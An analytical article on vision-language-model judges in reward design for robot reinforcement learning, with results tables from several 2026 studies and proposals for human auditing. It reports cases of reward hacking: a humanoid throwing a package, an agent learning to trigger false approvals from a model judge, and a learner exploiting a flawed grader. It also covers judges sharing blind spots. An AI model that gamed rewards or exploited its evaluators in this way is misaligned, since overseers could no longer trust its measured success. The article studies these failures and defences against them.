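An agent can reach the goal in a way the instruction rules out, and a success rate won't show it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. When trained with a reward from *Eureka*, the humanoid threw the package to the target.

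Their search breaks the instruction into steps and has a vision-language model, GPT-5, judge each one:

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into about five to ten subtasks and writes reward functions with a component for each. There are four candidates per round for robot arms and eight for humanoids.
2. The inner loop trains a policy on each candidate and records three rollouts.
3. GPT-5 looks at 20 images from each rollout and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. A candidate's fitness is the average of these scores.
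4. GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask to rule out a fault it has found, then revises the best reward function. The search runs for five rounds.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its chest. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing with the chest earned almost no reward.

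Lee and colleagues compared the method with the benchmarks' own rewards and with *Eureka*, which used the same model and training budget. For the alignment score, GPT-4.1 rated how well five videos of each final policy followed the instruction. The benchmarks' own formulas determined success.

| Method | Alignment, 12 robot-arm tasks | Success | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
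| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| *Eureka* | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two searches produced similar results on the short robot-arm tasks. The difference in alignment appeared on the humanoid tasks, where there are more ways to reach the goal. A search took 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a robot-arm task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

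On two tasks, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to *Eureka* one at a time. Adding the visual analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The rise in success is more convincing because no model judged it. The alignment scores depend entirely on GPT-4.1, and Lee and colleagues don't report checking them against human judgements. They chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 to reduce bias, but OpenAI makes both models.

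The search also uses a metric, since the prompts contain the benchmark's success condition and the previous best policy's success rate. More seriously, GPT-5 sees each candidate's reward code and reward values while it scores the rollout, and it is prompted to support its scores with both images and reward values. A "hand contact" component that wrongly reads 0.9 then counts as evidence that the hands are touching the package. This breaks the rule that a candidate must not be able to alter its own score. A designer can test for the problem by showing the judge the same images with another candidate's reward values, and can avoid it by withholding the values until selection is over.

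### What model judges miss

All three systems use a model instead of a formula to judge behaviour. The designer no longer has to write down a standard of good behaviour, but can no longer read it either, and the search may select behaviour that the model wrongly approves of. None of the three studies tested whether this happened. The closest evidence comes from *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated walking robots both with formulas and with a panel of three vision-language models. The panel saw each robot from three angles and received facts from the simulator. A four-legged robot trots by moving diagonally opposite legs together, and paces by moving the legs on the same side together.

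| Gait and method | Panel's rating out of 5 | Accuracy by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trot, *ROOT* | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot, *Language to Rewards* | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot, LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Pace, *ROOT* | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Pace, *Language to Rewards* | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| Pace, LAPP | 4.17 | 7.5% |

LAPP learns its reward from a language model's preferences. The formula multiplies scores for staying up, holding the commanded speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly, so a low result means at least one of these went badly wrong. The panel barely distinguished a trot that scored 87% from one that scored 10%. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that model ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

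However, the formula can be wrong instead of the models. When people compared robots on three other gaits, they preferred those from *ROOT* in 51% to 63% of pairs, including on two gaits where the formula ranked another method first. These comparisons did not include the trot and the pace, where the models and the formula disagreed most.

Training an agent directly on a model's judgements puts them under stronger optimisation pressure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a simulated robot arm whenever a vision-language model judged that the arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often judged the task complete as soon as the arm picked something up, and the agent learned to produce these false positives.

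An evolutionary search applies less pressure to exploit a judge's errors, because the agent never receives the verdict and the outer loop only chooses among a few dozen policies. Exploitation also depends on how often the learner encounters an error. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a language model learned mathematics with a model judge as its only reward. One judge was deliberately flawed and accepted any answer outside the required box. One learner exploited this flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, but another produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never exploited it.

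Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false approvals by tuning the judge's instruction on a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second model keeps rewriting the instruction $p$ to raise

$$\text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished ones that it accepts. Because TPR has a small weight, a false approval lowers the score far more than a missed success. The tuning can therefore settle on a judge that never approves anything, so they repeat it from several starting points. A designer could tune the judge of a reward search in the same way, on rollouts from the first round. Another option is a judge trained for the job, such as *Robometer* (2026), a reward model trained on comparisons of robot videos. Its preference accuracy on pairs of different quality was 27%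 higher than a prompted general model's, although the general model saw only the last frame of each video.

### When the writer and the judge share a blind spot

If the model that writes the reward can't distinguish a proper trot from a wrong one, a similar model used as the judge probably can't either. The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 for both jobs, LEARN-Opt uses GPT-4.1-nano for both, and the Gran Turismo search uses two models from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

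A second judge helps less than one might hope because judges can make the same errors. Two judges that each get 18% of pairs wrong would both be wrong on about 3% if their errors were independent, but on up to 18% if their errors coincided. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judging model agreed with each other more than with human labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors but still shared a blind spot. Asking the judge about each pair of clips in both orders can expose some shared errors, which show up as contradictions. But if both models reject the true claim in a pair and accept the false one, the error can't be detected from their answers.

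These four studies used text, and nobody seems to have measured whether reward writers and rollout judges make the same errors. Fault in collisions may be one place to look. All 200 Gran Turismo rewards penalised collisions, but none of the ten most common kinds of term depends on who caused the collision. GT Sophy's reward includes a term intended to account for fault.

### Checking the judge against people

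A judge that usually agrees with people can still pick a bad winner. Suppose that 5% of candidates train agents with a fault that people notice and the judge doesn't, and that the fault makes these agents look best to the judge. If the judge otherwise agrees with people completely, it will disagree with them only on the 9.5% of random pairs that contain exactly one faulty agent. It would then agree with people more often than people agreed with one another in Gran Turismo. But the risk grows with the number of candidates, as it does with loopholes in a metric. A faulty agent wins 23% of the time among five candidates and 98% among 80.

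People should therefore check the pairs that determine the search's outcome as well as random ones. In each round, they could compare the judge's winner with the runner-up and with one agent the judge rejected, without knowing the judge's choice. They should also check pairs on which the judge and a simple measure disagree, such as the trots above. If people agree with the judge much less often on the winners than on random pairs, the search is probably exploiting the judge, and the designer should correct the judge's instruction and rank the saved policies again. These checks must continue in later rounds, because agreement on clumsy early agents is weak evidence of agreement on polished later ones.

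Watching both three-minute recordings for each of 100 pairs takes only ten hours, while the 20 short training runs in one Gran Turismo search use roughly 960 GPU-hours, judging by the ten days that a full GT Sophy run takes. With 100 pairs, the measured agreement has a standard error of about four points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 74% to 60%.

People who watch the videos would notice a humanoid pushing with its chest, a car cutting across the grass, or a model judge that trusted a faulty reward value. They would miss most of what happens after the third minute, so a search that uses a model as the judge needs the same automatic crash counts and force measurements as a search with human judges.
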